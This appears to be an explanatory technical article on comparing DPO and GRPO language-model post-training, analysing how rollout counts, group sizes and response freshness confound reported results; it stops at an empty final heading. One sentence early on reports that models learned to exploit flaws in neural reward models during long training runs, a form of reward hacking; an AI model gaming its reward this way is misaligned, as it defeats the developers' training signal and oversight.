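# Unequal generation budgets in comparisons of DPO and GRPO

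## What do DPO and GRPO generate, and what do they learn from?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are two methods for post-training a language model, which means changing how it responds after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Both compare responses to the same prompt. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, while GRPO reinforces the responses in a group that scored above the group's average. Some researchers who compare the two methods report a clear lead for GRPO. But a GRPO run usually generates and scores far more text than a DPO run, so a difference in results may come from the method or from the extra text.

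Both methods need some judgement of which responses are good. For open-ended requests, the judgement comes from people or from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human or machine comparisons to give responses numerical scores. For tasks with a checkable answer, developers can use a verifiable reward, where a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against test cases, and usually returns 1 or 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for its reasoning model, with rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws in such reward models during long training runs.

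### The two losses

DPO came first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that earlier work on human feedback had optimised with reinforcement learning: earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model. That objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over a constant β and then normalised. Turned round, the solution expresses the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and so the prompt's term cancels. What remains is a loss with no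 reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset 𝒟 of such triples. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, assigns to response y. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The ratio q(y) measures how much likelier y is under the model in training than under the reference. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the first update the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and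 the loss is log 2. Each step then raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with most weight on the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

This formula has no term for where the two responses came from. A person, a different model, or an earlier version of the same model could have written them.

GRPO is different in this respect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which Shao and colleagues introduced the method, has the model produce G responses y_1, …, y_G to a prompt, scores each to get rewards r_1, …, r_G, and converts every reward into an advantage:

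$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that G is 16, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and four responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all sixteen are correct or all sixteen are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. With these rewards, the model therefore learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses.

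Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{m_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]}{G\,|y_i|}\right]$$

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

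The average 𝔼 runs over prompts and over groups of responses sampled from π_old, the version of the model that generated them. |y_i| is the length of response i in tokens (words or word fragments), y_{i,t} is its t-th token, and y_{i,<t} is everything before that token. The quantity m_{i,t} is the part of the objective that makes the token more or less likely, depending on the response's advantage. The ratio ρ measures how much more likely the token has become since it was generated. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio has left that range in the rewarded direction. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Implementations vary. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement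 Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and many runs set β to zero or close to it.

GRPO needs a group of responses to compute the mean reward in its advantage. Its parent algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and estimates the expected reward from the rewards of several responses, which takes less memory but more samples. DPO needs no such estimate because the rejected response already supplies the comparison.

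### Five quantities behind "samples per prompt"

A figure such as "16 samples per prompt" can refer to the responses a run generates, scores, or uses in the loss. It also leaves out how many distinct prompts the run uses and how many times it passes over them. Runs that match on one of these five numbers often differ on others.

A run can generate more responses than it trains on. A GRPO variant in *QLPO* (2026) generates and scores 16 responses for each prompt, then selects eight and updates the model only on those. Ordinary GRPO with a group size of eight trains on the same number but generates half as many, so the paper also ran GRPO with a group size of 16. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards every group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, after generating and scoring them. Standard GRPO keeps such groups in the batch but learns nothing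 from their rewards.

Methods also differ in how many evaluations they need to score responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports responses, evaluations and training stages separately for three iterative preference-training methods, and the methods' ranking depends on which is counted. XPO generates 16 responses per prompt and needs 16 evaluations by a judge model. INPO generates only eight responses but needs 20 evaluations because it compares responses with one another repeatedly. DENPO generates eight responses, needs 16 evaluations and trains in two stages instead of one. A single "sample count" would not convey both the number of responses and the number of evaluations.

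The gap between the number of responses generated and the number used for training can be largest for DPO, because its loss always takes two responses, however many were generated to find them.

A DPO pair can require no new generation if it comes from an existing dataset, whose responses were generated before the DPO run. Rafailov and colleagues noted that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets, and they did so for dialogue, using 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. Each conversation ends with two responses from an unidentified language model and a human judgment of which is better. A pair can also require one new response, if the trainer uses a written reference answer as the chosen response and a single sample from the model as the rejected one. It requires two in the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, in which the reference model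 answers each prompt twice and people choose the better answer.

Making one pair can also require generating a whole pool of candidate responses. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues scored every response in the pool with a reward model and kept the highest and the lowest. For mathematics, they chose a random correct response as the chosen one and a random incorrect response as the rejected one. If the responses were all correct or all incorrect, they could not form a pair and skipped the prompt. In a run that combined mathematics with chat, they allowed for skipping roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch. This implies that the pairability, the share of prompts whose pool yields a pair, was about half. Responses to skipped prompts still count towards the generation budget, which includes everything a run generates, even what it discards.

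Short definitions of DPO tend to leave out any generation done before training to build the preference pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as learning from preferences "without online generations", and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) says it requires no on-policy rollout. A rollout is one complete response sampled for training, and it is on-policy if the model being trained produced it. Both descriptions are correct about the training loop, but building the pairs beforehand may have taken no rollouts or as many as eight per prompt.

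### A ledger for 10,000 prompts

This example uses three passes over 10,000 prompts. It assumes that every prompt yields a DPO pair, that the DPO runs build these pairs before training and reuse them on each pass, and that GRPO samples a new group of 16 responses each time it visits a prompt.

| Method and source of responses | Rollouts for one pass | Rollouts for three passes | Responses entering the loss over three passes |
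|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ready-made pairs | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
| DPO, written answer against one sampled response | 10,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| DPO, sampled pair | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| DPO, best and worst of eight | 80,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 480,000 |

Each of the four DPO runs trains on 20,000 responses, passing over them three times, but their generation budgets range from zero to 80,000 responses. GRPO generates 24 times as many responses as DPO with sampled pairs and six times as many as DPO with the best and worst of eight. In the second comparison, a factor of two comes from group size (16 against eight), and a factor of three comes from GRPO sampling new responses on every pass while DPO reuses its old pairs. A paper that reports only "G = 16 for GRPO, n = 8 for DPO" therefore omits the larger factor.

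GRPO does not always generate more rollouts than DPO. With a group size of two, GRPO would generate 60,000 rollouts over the three passes, fewer than the 80,000 used to pick DPO's best and worst of eight. Rollouts can also vary in length from fifty tokens to fifty thousand, and generating a token, scoring it and training on it take different amounts of computation.

Actual runs are much larger. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers trained the model's precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps and 1.6 passes over the data. That is about 5.3 million responses to about 208,000 distinct questions, or 25.6 per question. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. The original GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so one full pass would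 have required about 9.2 million responses. A DPO run that sampled one pair of responses for each of the same questions would have needed about 288,000.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

The ledger counts responses without regard to which version of the model produced them, but the version matters because the model changes as it trains. After a thousand updates, the model may no longer make a mistake that was typical of it at the start, and it then learns little from a pair that corrects that mistake. Here, "freshness" refers to how recent a version of the model produced the responses it learns from.

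Lanchantin and colleagues vary how recent the model that generates the responses is. They run two copies of the model, one that trains and one that generates, and copy the trainer's weights to the generator after every s updates. In online training s is 1, so each update uses responses from the latest model. In semi-online training s is larger; they tried 5, 10 and 100. In offline training s is infinite, so the generator keeps its starting weights and can generate all the responses before the first update.

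In practice, people apply the labels more loosely than the definitions allow. *DeepSeekMath* classes DPO as offline and GRPO as online, and most people use the names that way. But for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches with one update on each, so the model had already been updated fifteen times when it trained on the last batch. This GRPO run was semi-online by Lanchantin and colleagues' measure, with s equal to 16. DPO can run at any s, because its loss does not depend on where the pair came from. If DPO in the ledger drew a new pool of eight on every pass, it would generate 240,000 rollouts instead of 80,000. With a pool of 16, it would generate 480,000, as many as GRPO.

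Freshness and budget are separate, although they usually change together. Changing s alone affects which version of the model answers the prompts, but not the number of answers. One could match GRPO's 480,000 rollouts offline by sampling 48 responses to each prompt from the starting model, but hardly anyone would choose to, which is one reason the two effects are hard to separate in published results. *DeepSeekMath* is an early example. It compares two versions of a small model fine-tuned on its own correct answers, one using answers from the starting model (offline) and one using answers from the current model (online). The two performed similarly early in training, but the online version was clearly better later. Both used the same loss, so the loss cannot explain the gap. *DeepSeekMath* attributes the gap to freshness, which is the natural explanation, though a run that keeps sampling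 may also train on more distinct answers than one that samples once.

Comparing ordinary offline DPO with ordinary online GRPO changes the loss, the freshness of the responses and the generation budget all at once. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows how easy it is to overlook the last two. It tests many post-training methods in one framework, with the same models, data and optimiser, and describes the design as "varying only the loss function". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 58.0% with GRPO and 49.1% with DPO. But DPO learned from pairs collected before training, whereas GRPO sampled four new responses at each visit to a prompt and took about six times as long as plain supervised fine-tuning. In a ranking of influences, Li attributes about nine points to online rather than offline training and about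 one point to the choice of loss, which fits the set-up well. Elsewhere, however, Li treats the same 8.9-point lead as partial evidence against the theoretical equivalence of GRPO and DPO that Wu and colleagues argued for in 2025. The lead can't support that conclusion, because the two runs also differed in response freshness and generation budget. Nor did the lead hold across settings. On the harder MATH problems the same two models scored 26.6% and 26.5%, and at 0.5 billion parameters DPO was ahead on GSM8K by a point and a half.

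Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO both offline and with online sampling, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the training data. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, offline DPO scored 53.7%, GRPO 58.1%, and online DPO 58.7%. The difference between GRPO and online DPO is within the margin of error, so the loss contributed little or nothing to GRPO's lead over offline DPO in this setting. That lead must have come from training on newer responses, more of them, or both.

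When GRPO outperforms DPO in a reported comparison, some or all of the lead may therefore come from the extra responses GRPO generated and scored. Letting DPO generate and score as many responses would show how much of the lead remains.

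## How can extra samples raise GRPO's score?

Sampling sixteen responses to a prompt can help a GRPO run even if GRPO's loss is no better than DPO's. A larger group is more likely to contain both correct and incorrect responses, and it may include a correct answer that two attempts would have missed. It also makes each update less noisy and puts more text into the loss. GRPO also generates new text each time it revisits a prompt. DPO could get most of these benefits from the same samples.

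### More prompts yield a mixed group

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns only from mixed groups. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt, which is the probability that a single response is correct. The model samples the G responses independently, so all of them are correct with probability p^G and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

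At p = 0.1, two responses are both correct 1% of the time and both incorrect 81% of the time, so 18% of such prompts are usable. Eight responses are all incorrect 43% of the time, which leaves 57% usable. With sixteen responses, 81% are usable.

| Success rate | Mixed with 2 samples | Mixed with 8 samples | Mixed with 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.1 | 18% | 57% | 81% |
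| p = 0.02 | 4% | 15% | 28% |

Going from eight samples to sixteen barely changes the usable share at p = 0.5 but nearly doubles it at p = 0.02. The formula is symmetrical, so p = 0.9 gives the same figures as p = 0.1. On an easy prompt, the extra samples help by including a rare failure instead of a rare success.

A DPO run that samples its own pairs also needs one correct and one incorrect response per prompt, so the same formula gives the chance that a prompt yields a pair, with the candidate pool size n in place of G. DPO with two samples and GRPO with sixteen therefore learn from different sets of prompts, regardless of how their losses differ. With 3,000 prompts, a thousand at each success rate in the table, two samples per prompt yield about 720 pairs, 70% of them from the easiest thousand and 5% from the hardest. Sixteen samples yield about 2,090 mixed groups, 48% from the easiest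 thousand and 13% from the hardest. GRPO gets almost three times as many usable prompts, and they are harder on average. A DPO run with a pool of sixteen would start with the same set of prompts as GRPO.

This holds when a program marks answers right or wrong. With a reward model, both methods can use nearly every prompt, because two responses rarely get exactly the same score.

Real prompt sets mix many success rates, so the formula can't be applied to the average alone. If a model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the others, its average is 50% but it never produces a mixed group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula prompt by prompt to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The expected share of mixed groups was 41% with four samples,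 56% with eight, 68% with sixteen and 83% with 64. More samples would make some of the 11.2% of problems that the model always or never solved usable. Bay and Yearick call these problems irreducible, meaning that no group size would help, which is too strong because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts in slightly more than half of cases.

Success rates also change during training. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) recorded the share of mixed groups over whole GRPO runs with a group size of eight. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share was 45.8% on mathematics and 37.2% on logic puzzles. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 53.4% and 42.8%. The model learned nothing from the rollouts in the other groups, which made up roughly half or more of the total.

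They also tested whether a larger share of mixed groups helps. They first trained the model briefly on 512 prompts to estimate how each prompt's success rate would change. In the main run, they more often sampled prompts that seemed likely to start yielding mixed groups. For the smaller model, the share of mixed groups on mathematics rose from 45.8% to 60.7%, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. The loss and the group size stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that mixed groups matter, although accuracy rose much less than the share of mixed groups did. The preparation also used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run, so the budgets were not quite equal.

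### Rare correct answers to hard prompts

When a group on a hard prompt is mixed, it is nearly always because the model happened to find a correct answer. GRPO then gives that answer a large weight. If one response in sixteen is correct, its advantage is +3.87, while each incorrect response gets −0.26. DPO could use the same response as the chosen half of a pair, but only if someone had sampled it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, two attempts will both fail 96% of the time.

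Finding such answers does not always raise the average score. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the group size from 8 to 2,048. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most once in sixteen attempts, larger groups were best for raising the share that the model could solve at least once in four tries, and smaller groups were best for raising the share it solved on all four. For average reward, the best group size was smaller on hard problems than on easy ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to very large groups using most of the budget on problems the model keeps failing, when more updates on partly solved problems would have brought a surer gain. On problems the model had failed 128 times out of 128, training with larger groups helped it solve more of them at least once but lowered the average reward. A comparison of DPO and GRPO that reports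 only average accuracy can therefore miss some of the benefit of large groups.

### Less noise in each update

Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters would raise the expected reward. A training run can only estimate it from the responses it has sampled. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that GRPO's estimate for one prompt is an average over all pairs of responses in the group:

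$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_i - v_j)(r_i - r_j), \qquad v_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here v_i is the change in the parameters that would most increase the log-probability of response i. This version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pairs with equal rewards add nothing to the sum, so only pairs of one correct and one incorrect response count. A group of sixteen responses with four correct contains 48 such pairs, while a DPO example contains one. But the 48 pairs reuse the same sixteen responses, so they are much less useful than 48 pairs sampled separately.

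Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact error of this estimate, its expected squared distance from the true gradient, when an update uses B prompts with G responses each:

$$\text{error} = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from one prompt to another, and c₂ measures the randomness of the responses to a single prompt. The c₃ term arises because the prompt's expected reward is unknown, so GRPO estimates it from the other responses in the group. If B stays the same, a larger group shrinks the c₂ and c₃ terms but not the c₁ term.

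Zhou and colleagues measured GRPO's error on 500 arithmetic questions with models of half a billion parameters. The error fell steadily as the group size rose from 4 to 64. With eight responses per prompt, it was already close to the error of an ideal estimator that uses each prompt's true expected reward. Beyond eight, larger groups help mainly by averaging over more responses, which adding prompts would also do.

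Less noise should help training, but it may not raise the final score. Zhou and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the gap between the model's reward and the best attainable reward falls as the error falls, but they note that lowering this limit does not guarantee a smaller gap. In their training runs on school mathematics, most differences in accuracy between group sizes were not statistically significant.

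### More text in the loss, and new text on every pass

Even when both methods generate the same number of responses, GRPO trains on its whole group and DPO on only two. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many responses and uses only the correct ones as supervised training examples. On two of the paper's three training sets, both methods generated 19,200 responses. GRPO sampled eight responses to each of eight prompts for 300 updates, and the fine-tuning run sampled 192 responses to each of 100 prompts in advance. GRPO trained once on every response, while fine-tuning made several passes over the correct ones. This difference is deliberate, because learning from failures is part of what separates the methods. On the third set, which supplied the paper's central comparison, fine-tuning had only 14,016 responses against GRPO's 19,200.

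It is hard to tell how much the extra text in the loss contributes. In the test where both methods generated sixteen responses per prompt, *QLPO* trained on eight selected responses and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO, which trained on all sixteen. The selection took length into account and made the model's answers about half as long, so the test changed more than the amount of text. Still, leaving half of the responses out of the loss did no obvious harm.

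Repeated passes also multiply GRPO's budget, as in the ledger for 10,000 prompts. If a prompt's success rate stayed at 0.02, three visits with sixteen samples each would produce at least one mixed group 62% of the time. A single pool of 48 samples from the starting model would be mixed equally often. But later visits sample from the updated model. By the third pass the success rate may have risen to 0.1, which would raise the chance of a mixed group on that visit from 28% to 81%.

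As the model improves, a prompt eventually becomes useless for training because the model produces only correct responses to it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts that showed no learning, even though it visited each prompt about 80 times. GRPO did learn once the training set had grown to 1,000 prompts. The paper attributes the earlier failure to groups in which every response earned the same reward, which it says had become the case for most of the 30 prompts, but it does not report how many. New responses to old prompts become less useful as this happens, and a count of rollouts does not reflect the decline.

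### The same sixteen rollouts, divided two ways

In the comparisons of two samples with sixteen, the larger group also used more samples in total. Suppose instead that a run generates exactly sixteen rollouts and that every prompt has a success rate of 0.1. Sampling pairs on eight different prompts gives 8 × 0.18 = 1.44 mixed pairs on average, while sampling one group of sixteen gives 0.81 mixed groups. The pairs therefore provide almost twice as many usable prompts, although the group of sixteen is much more likely to be mixed than any single pair.

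At p = 0.5, the same budget yields four times as many mixed pairs as mixed groups. At p = 0.02, it yields almost as many groups as pairs, with 0.28 mixed groups and 0.31 mixed pairs. When correct answers are that rare, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G times p, so doubling the group size roughly doubles that chance but halves the number of prompts the budget covers. On very hard prompts, the number of usable groups therefore depends on the total budget and hardly at all on how it is divided.

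At p = 0.1, both arrangements produce 1.6 correct responses on average. With pairs, 1.44 of these are matched with an incorrect response, and the other 0.16 are wasted in pairs where both are correct. About thirteen of the sixteen rollouts go unused because they are in unanimous pairs, and nearly all of those rollouts are wrong. The single group is unanimous 18.5% of the time, so it leaves only three rollouts unused on average. However, it can waste samples on repeated successes. When it contains three correct answers, the second and third sharpen a comparison on a prompt that was already usable, while seven other prompts go unsampled.

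In the experiments of *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), rollouts in all-incorrect groups were the longest, so these unused failures made up a larger share of the generated tokens than of the rollouts. DAPO discards unanimous groups and draws replacements, which fills each update with mixed groups but requires more rollouts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) tested a method that samples a few responses first and uses the rest of the budget on prompts that look informative. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method matched GRPO's accuracy using two-thirds of GRPO's rollouts, and DAPO's accuracy using a quarter of DAPO's.

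The error formula allows the same test for noise. With the total N = BG held fixed, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right)$$

A larger group now leaves room for fewer prompts, which raises the first term, but it also lowers the last term. The error is smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Gong and colleagues estimated that, partway through training, c₃/c₁ was 291 on GSM8K and 7 on a synthetic task of converting numbers between bases, which makes the best group sizes about 18 and 4.

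These estimates can separate the effect of generating more responses from the effect of putting them in larger groups. On GSM8K, going from two responses per prompt to sixteen, with the same number of prompts, cuts the error by a factor of about 14. Generating the same number of responses in pairs, on eight times as many prompts, would cut it by a factor of 8, so the larger groups account for the remaining factor of 1.7. On base conversion, going from two to sixteen cuts the error by a factor of only 5.5, so more pairs would have cut it further. The figures are rough because Gong and colleagues computed the ratios from the last four of the model's 28 layers, and their formula assumes a simpler optimiser than most runs use.

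Cheng and colleagues distinguish the total number of responses from how it is divided by writing the total as the product of prompts per update, responses per prompt, and number of updates. A comparison of DPO with two samples and GRPO with sixteen changes both the total and its division, so it cannot show which change helped. A larger total also does not always help much. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), raising the responses per question from 8 to as many as 32 improved GRPO and DAPO only modestly.

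Theory gives no universal answer on how to divide a budget between prompts and responses per prompt, partly because some rollouts take more compute than others. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound that strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt if every rollout takes the same compute. But the model must process each new prompt before answering it, and it can reuse that processing for further responses to the same prompt. Long prompts with short answers therefore justify more responses per prompt than the bound suggests.

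### The size of a GRPO step

Counting usable prompts treats a mixed pair and a mixed group of sixteen as equals. Bay and Yearick give an identity that shows how they differ. Suppose that k of the G responses are correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is then √(k(G−k))/G. GRPO multiplies each response's advantage by v_i and averages over the group. When the terms for correct and incorrect responses are collected separately, the step becomes

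$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar v_{+} - \bar v_{-}\right)$$

where v̄₊ is the average of v_i over the correct responses and v̄₋ the average over the incorrect ones. The step moves the model towards its correct responses and away from its incorrect ones, and the group's standard deviation sets the multiplier. A unanimous group has a multiplier of zero. A mixed pair has a multiplier of 0.5, the largest possible, while a group with one correct response in sixteen has 0.24. The pair's contrast, however, rests on a single response on each side and is noisier.

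From this identity Bay and Yearick derive a rule for choosing the group size. In a very large group the share of correct responses settles at p, and the multiplier at √(p(1−p)). In a small group the share fluctuates, and since the square-root curve bends downwards, fluctuations reduce the average multiplier. The reduction is approximately a fraction 1/(8Gp(1−p)) of the large-group value. Setting this equal to a tolerated shortfall e gives

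$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\,e\,p(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.1 and a tolerated shortfall of 10%, the rule gives 1/(8 × 0.1 × 0.09), or about 14 responses, but the exact number is 22. The approximation does not fully account for unanimous groups, and at p = 0.1 all 14 responses are incorrect 23% of the time. The error is worst for small groups on very easy or very hard prompts. At p = 0.05, the rule gives 26 for a 10% shortfall, but the exact number is 42. For a 1% shortfall, it gives 263, close to the exact 273.

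The identity is exact for right-or-wrong rewards on the first update after sampling, before clipping can take effect, and it leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the division by response length. Only the first of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's sixteen updates per batch of responses would meet these conditions. The group-size rule also assumes that the contrast v̄₊ − v̄₋ is the same in every group. This holds in Bay and Yearick's simulation, where each prompt has a single adjustable success probability. In a language model, the contrast varies with the responses sampled, and Bay and Yearick have not tested the rule in a language-model training run.

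The rule also uses a very large GRPO group as its standard, but falling short of that standard does not mean learning less. With 2-GRPO, which samples two responses per prompt, the average multiplier at p = 0.1 is 0.09, against 0.30 for a very large group, a shortfall of 70% by the rule's measure. Yet the average step of 2-GRPO is exactly the gradient of the success rate, the quantity most benchmarks report. Very large groups optimize a different objective, because they divide that gradient by √(p(1−p)). Compared with 2-GRPO, this gives a prompt at p = 0.02 about 3.6 times as much weight relative to one at p = 0.5. Extra samples therefore shift weight towards the hardest and easiest prompts. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the added weight on the hardest prompts improves results beyond the difficulty range seen in training.

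## Does GRPO need large groups?

Extra samples can help a GRPO run in several ways, and the simplest way to test how much they help is to compare GRPO runs with different group sizes. If two responses per prompt work about as well as sixteen, a difference in samples per prompt cannot explain much of any lead GRPO has over DPO. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Takes Two* that two are nearly enough, and that GRPO with a group size of two (2-GRPO) is in effect an online version of DPO.

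### Why two responses might be enough

The usual argument for large groups is that the mean of sixteen rewards estimates the model's success rate on a prompt better than the mean of two. Wu and colleagues reply that GRPO works because it contrasts correct responses with incorrect ones, and that this contrast does not need an accurate mean. With right-or-wrong rewards, and without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, they rewrite GRPO's objective as

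$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar\rho_{+} - \bar\rho_{-}\big)\right]$$

Here p̂ is the share of correct responses in the group, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. ρ̄₊ is the average of ρ over the correct responses, with each ρ capped at 1 + ε. ρ̄₋ is the average over the incorrect responses, with each ρ raised to at least 1 − ε. Bay and Yearick's identity for the size of a GRPO step has the same structure but leaves out this clipping.

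DPO also raises the probability of one response relative to another, using one pair at a time. GRPO compares all the correct responses in a group with all the incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a larger group only gives a better estimate of the averages over the correct and incorrect responses, just as a larger poll gives a better estimate of the same vote share.

The paper's definition of a contrastive loss is broad, however. It covers any loss that pushes the probability of some responses up and of others down, with whatever weight the designer gives each token. Since DPO and GRPO both fit this definition, they push a given pair of responses in the same directions, but they may push with different strength and produce different models.

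Wu and colleagues also argue that contrasting correct and incorrect responses reduces noise. They rely on control variates, a standard technique that subtracts a quantity correlated with the one being estimated, so that part of the random error cancels. GRPO subtracts the gradient of the incorrect responses at full strength. According to their proposition, this lowers the variance only if the covariance of the two gradients is at least half the variance of the incorrect one. They expect a positive correlation because the same model answers the same prompt, but they do not measure it. For any one prompt, the correct and incorrect responses are independent draws, so their covariance is zero, and a correlation could arise only from differences between prompts. This is the weakest step in the argument, but the case for small groups doesn't depend on it, because that case requires only that pairs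 give a usable estimate on average.

### The advantage in a group of two

When both responses earn the same reward, both advantages are zero. When only one is correct, the rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1 and the incorrect one gets −1.

Let x be the reward of one response and p the model's success rate on the prompt. A correct response gets +1 if its partner is incorrect, which happens with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. Its expected advantage is therefore 1 − p. An incorrect response gets −1 with probability p, so its expected advantage is −p. One expression covers both cases:

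$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid x] = x - p \qquad (G = 2)$$

In a very large group, the mean reward settles at p and the standard deviation at √(p(1−p)), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid x] \to \frac{x - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad (G \to \infty)$$

When the success rate p is 0.1, a correct response gets an average advantage of +0.9 in a pair and +3 in a very large group. In a pair, its advantage is +1 nine times in ten and 0 once in ten. Over many updates, the advantages from pairs average out to x − p, the reward minus the success rate, which is what a trainer who knew the exact success rate would use. Estimating the mean from two rewards therefore makes individual updates noisier, but not wrong on average.

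When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantage in a group of two can only be +1, −1 or 0. This also answers a textbook objection to small groups, that a standard deviation from a tiny sample can be badly misleading. William Gosset, writing as "Student", described the problem in 1908. Normalising by the standard deviation of two normally distributed observations produces values with infinite variance, but rewards of 1 and 0 are not normally distributed.

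The two expressions differ by a factor of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is why large groups give extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this factor and treat it as a design choice whose usefulness is still unknown. Their claim that group size affects only noise is more accurate for the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that version, the expected advantage is (x − p)(G − 1)/G, so changing the group size rescales every prompt by the same factor.

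The analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards. When a reward model gives graded scores, GRPO with a group of two assigns +1 and −1 to the responses whether their scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. This discards the size of the difference, as DPO does when it uses only which response won. A group of sixteen keeps some of that information, so results from math problems graded by a program may not carry over to open-ended requests.

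### The experiments with 2-GRPO

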